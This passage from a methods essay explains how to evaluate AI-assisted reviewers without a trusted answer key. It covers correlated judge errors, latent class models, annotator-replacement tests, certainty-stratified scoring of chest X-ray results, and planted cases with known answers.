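Choosing an adjudicator from another company gives little protection against shared errors, and choosing a more accurate one would probably help more. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity, and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 4.2% at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if their errors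 were independent. In the study, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

They also propose a check that needs no answer key. An evaluator separately asks two models whether a holder is under 13 and whether the same holder is 13 or over. If both models answer yes to both questions, they certainly share a mistake. The proportion of such cases is only a minimum estimate of how often the models share mistakes, because two models that both wrongly classify a child under 13 as 13 or over will pass the check if their answers are consistent.

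### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians have tried to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key by using latent class models, which treat the right answer as unobserved and infer it from the pattern of agreement among raters. Dawid and Skene's 1979 version estimates the answers from the votes, uses those answers to estimate each rater's error rates, and then uses the error rates to reweight the votes. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

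A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose that three raters answer yes-or-no questions, that each is equally accurate on both kinds of case, and that their errors are independent. If a is a rater's accuracy and c = 2a − 1, then raters 1 and 2 agree on a share (1 + c₁c₂)/2 of the cases. The three rates of agreement give c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃, and from these

c₁² = (c₁c₂ × c₁c₃) / c₂c₃.

This method estimates each rater's accuracy without using any known right answers. If every pair of raters agrees on 68% of cases, the product of each pair's c values is 0.36, so each c is 0.6 and each rater is right 80% of the time.

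Now suppose raters 1 and 2 both saw the same AI's output. All three are still right 80% of the time, but the first two now make mostly the same mistakes and agree on 90% of cases. Each still agrees with rater 3 on 68%. The formula then gives raters 1 and 2 an accuracy of 95% and rater 3 an accuracy of 70%. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the AI had made raters 1 and 2 much more accurate, when it had only made them agree more often.

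*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independent errors typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about nine percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40. Standard diagnostic checks of the model identified the correct pair in only 10% to 12% of the data sets, and wrongly flagged the two tests whose errors were independent in 50% to 65%.

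Shared errors also distort the inferred answers. Suppose two raters, each right 80% of the time, say "yes" because they copied the same AI, and an independent rater who is right 90% of the time says "no". If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, a model that treats all three as independent puts the odds of "yes" at (4 × 4) to 9, a probability of 64%. The two copied votes are one piece of evidence, so the odds should be 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three raters in which such a model assigns near certainty to the wrong answer, even with the correct accuracy for each rater. They also prove that adding judges does not always solve the problem. Their method, which allows for correlated errors, did better on three real datasets.

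Hui and Walter's method needs only two tests if researchers use both in two populations. In each population, the results fall into four groups (both positive, both negative, or one of each in either order). The four counts must add up to a known total, so each population gives three independent figures, or six altogether. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of each population that is truly positive. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the two tests' errors must be independent.

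A platform could use reported accounts as one population and randomly chosen accounts as the other. But reviewers may judge reported accounts less accurately, because these are often ambiguous. An assisted reviewer's errors are also not independent of the AI's.

More elaborate models can allow for shared errors, but evaluators have to specify the form those errors take. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on testing for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that data from ten or fewer tests can rarely distinguish one form from another, and proposes getting a definitive answer for some cases. If evaluators already know how often the key is wrong, they can use one of several correction formulas instead. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes one that gives upper and lower bounds rather than a single figure.

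### Scoring against a divided panel

If four of five experts on a panel call a post harassment, an evaluator can score "violation" as 0.8 and "no violation" as 0.2. Like scoring against people's stable views, this gives divided cases less influence on the measured gain from adding AI review. But the highest possible score on that post is 0.8, so it is hard to say what counts as a good score.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the experts as the benchmark. The test removes one expert from the panel and compares, case by case, how well the AI and that expert agree with the rest. It repeats this for each expert, and the AI passes if it wins a statistical comparison with at least half of them. The test needs at least three experts and between 50 and 100 cases.

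Calderon and colleagues designed the test to justify replacing annotators with AI, and they allow the AI to do slightly worse than a person because it is cheaper. An evaluator could run the same test on an AI-assisted reviewer to see whether that reviewer matches the panel better than another expert would. To claim that assistance improves review, the evaluator should set the allowance to zero.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every case, which rarely happens on a platform. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each case, replacing one with the AI's and checking how much the agreement falls. By default, it allows a 10% increase in disagreement, for example from 0.40 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance. Across 20 datasets, AI models passed in 71 of 201 combinations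 of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 cases were often enough for the test.

Both versions measure how well a label fits what the annotators have in common. If the annotators all misread the policy, an AI that makes the same mistake will pass. If the annotators saw the AI's output before labeling, its success would be circular. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the annotators then have too little in common to measure against.

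### Splitting the results by certainty

A single accuracy figure can also hide how divided the panel was. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently. They scored three other radiologists and several AI models against the majority label, and split the results by the size of the majority. The table shows F1 scores.

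| Finding | Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

For support devices, the model did slightly better than the radiologists where the panel was split, and far worse where it was unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If three radiologists in five would give the majority answer, another radiologist will match it about 60% of the time, and someone tossing a coin 50% of the time. Such cases barely distinguish an expert from a guesser, so a weak AI will appear nearly as good as a doctor on a dataset that contains many of them.

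The pattern varies in strength between findings. The gap for lung opacity hardly changed, and the large gap for enlarged hearts depends on very few patients, since only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed one. The gap in accuracy on those 162 X-rays was much smaller, with the radiologists at 98% and Gemini 3 at 91%. Five votes are also only a rough measure of certainty. If 80% of all radiologists would see a finding, a panel of five has about a one in three chance of agreeing unanimously that it is there and a one in four chance of splitting 3–2 in either direction.

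Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of certainty, along with the number of cases, the number of opinions per case and the share of positives. Evaluators testing hybrid review should report its gain over humans alone in the same way. A gain on unanimous cases is easier to believe than one found only on cases that divided the panel, where most of the gain in the knee X-ray study appeared. But a unanimous panel can still be wrong, and a gain on unanimous cases may not carry over to disputed ones.

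### Planting cases with known answers

A platform can also add accounts whose holders' ages it knows to the reviewers' normal queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are. These planted accounts measure the real accuracy of assisted and unassisted reviewers, and can also be used to check the panel. If the panel gets 8% of the planted accounts wrong, it probably gets more than 8% of the disputed ones wrong. As explained earlier, a flawed key can inflate a gain by up to twice its error rate, so a gain of less than 16 points on disputed accounts could come entirely from errors in the key.

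The main weakness of planted cases is that they tend to be easier than disputed ones, because their answers were clear enough to settle. Suppose 700 of 1,000 accounts are clear and 300 are disputed, and the AI's help raises reviewers' accuracy by four points on the clear accounts but lowers it by ten on the disputed ones. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2), but a test on clear planted accounts would show a four-point gain.

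Evaluators can make planted cases harder by hiding the evidence that settled them. A platform could collect accounts that its reviewers disagreed about before a passport settled the question, and show new reviewers each profile as it looked at the time. A hospital could use earlier mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. As in experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions, evaluators must reweight the results if the AI is wrong more often on these cases than in normal use.

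Even then, the planted accounts come only from people who sent in a passport, so they would probably include too few children who lied about their age.
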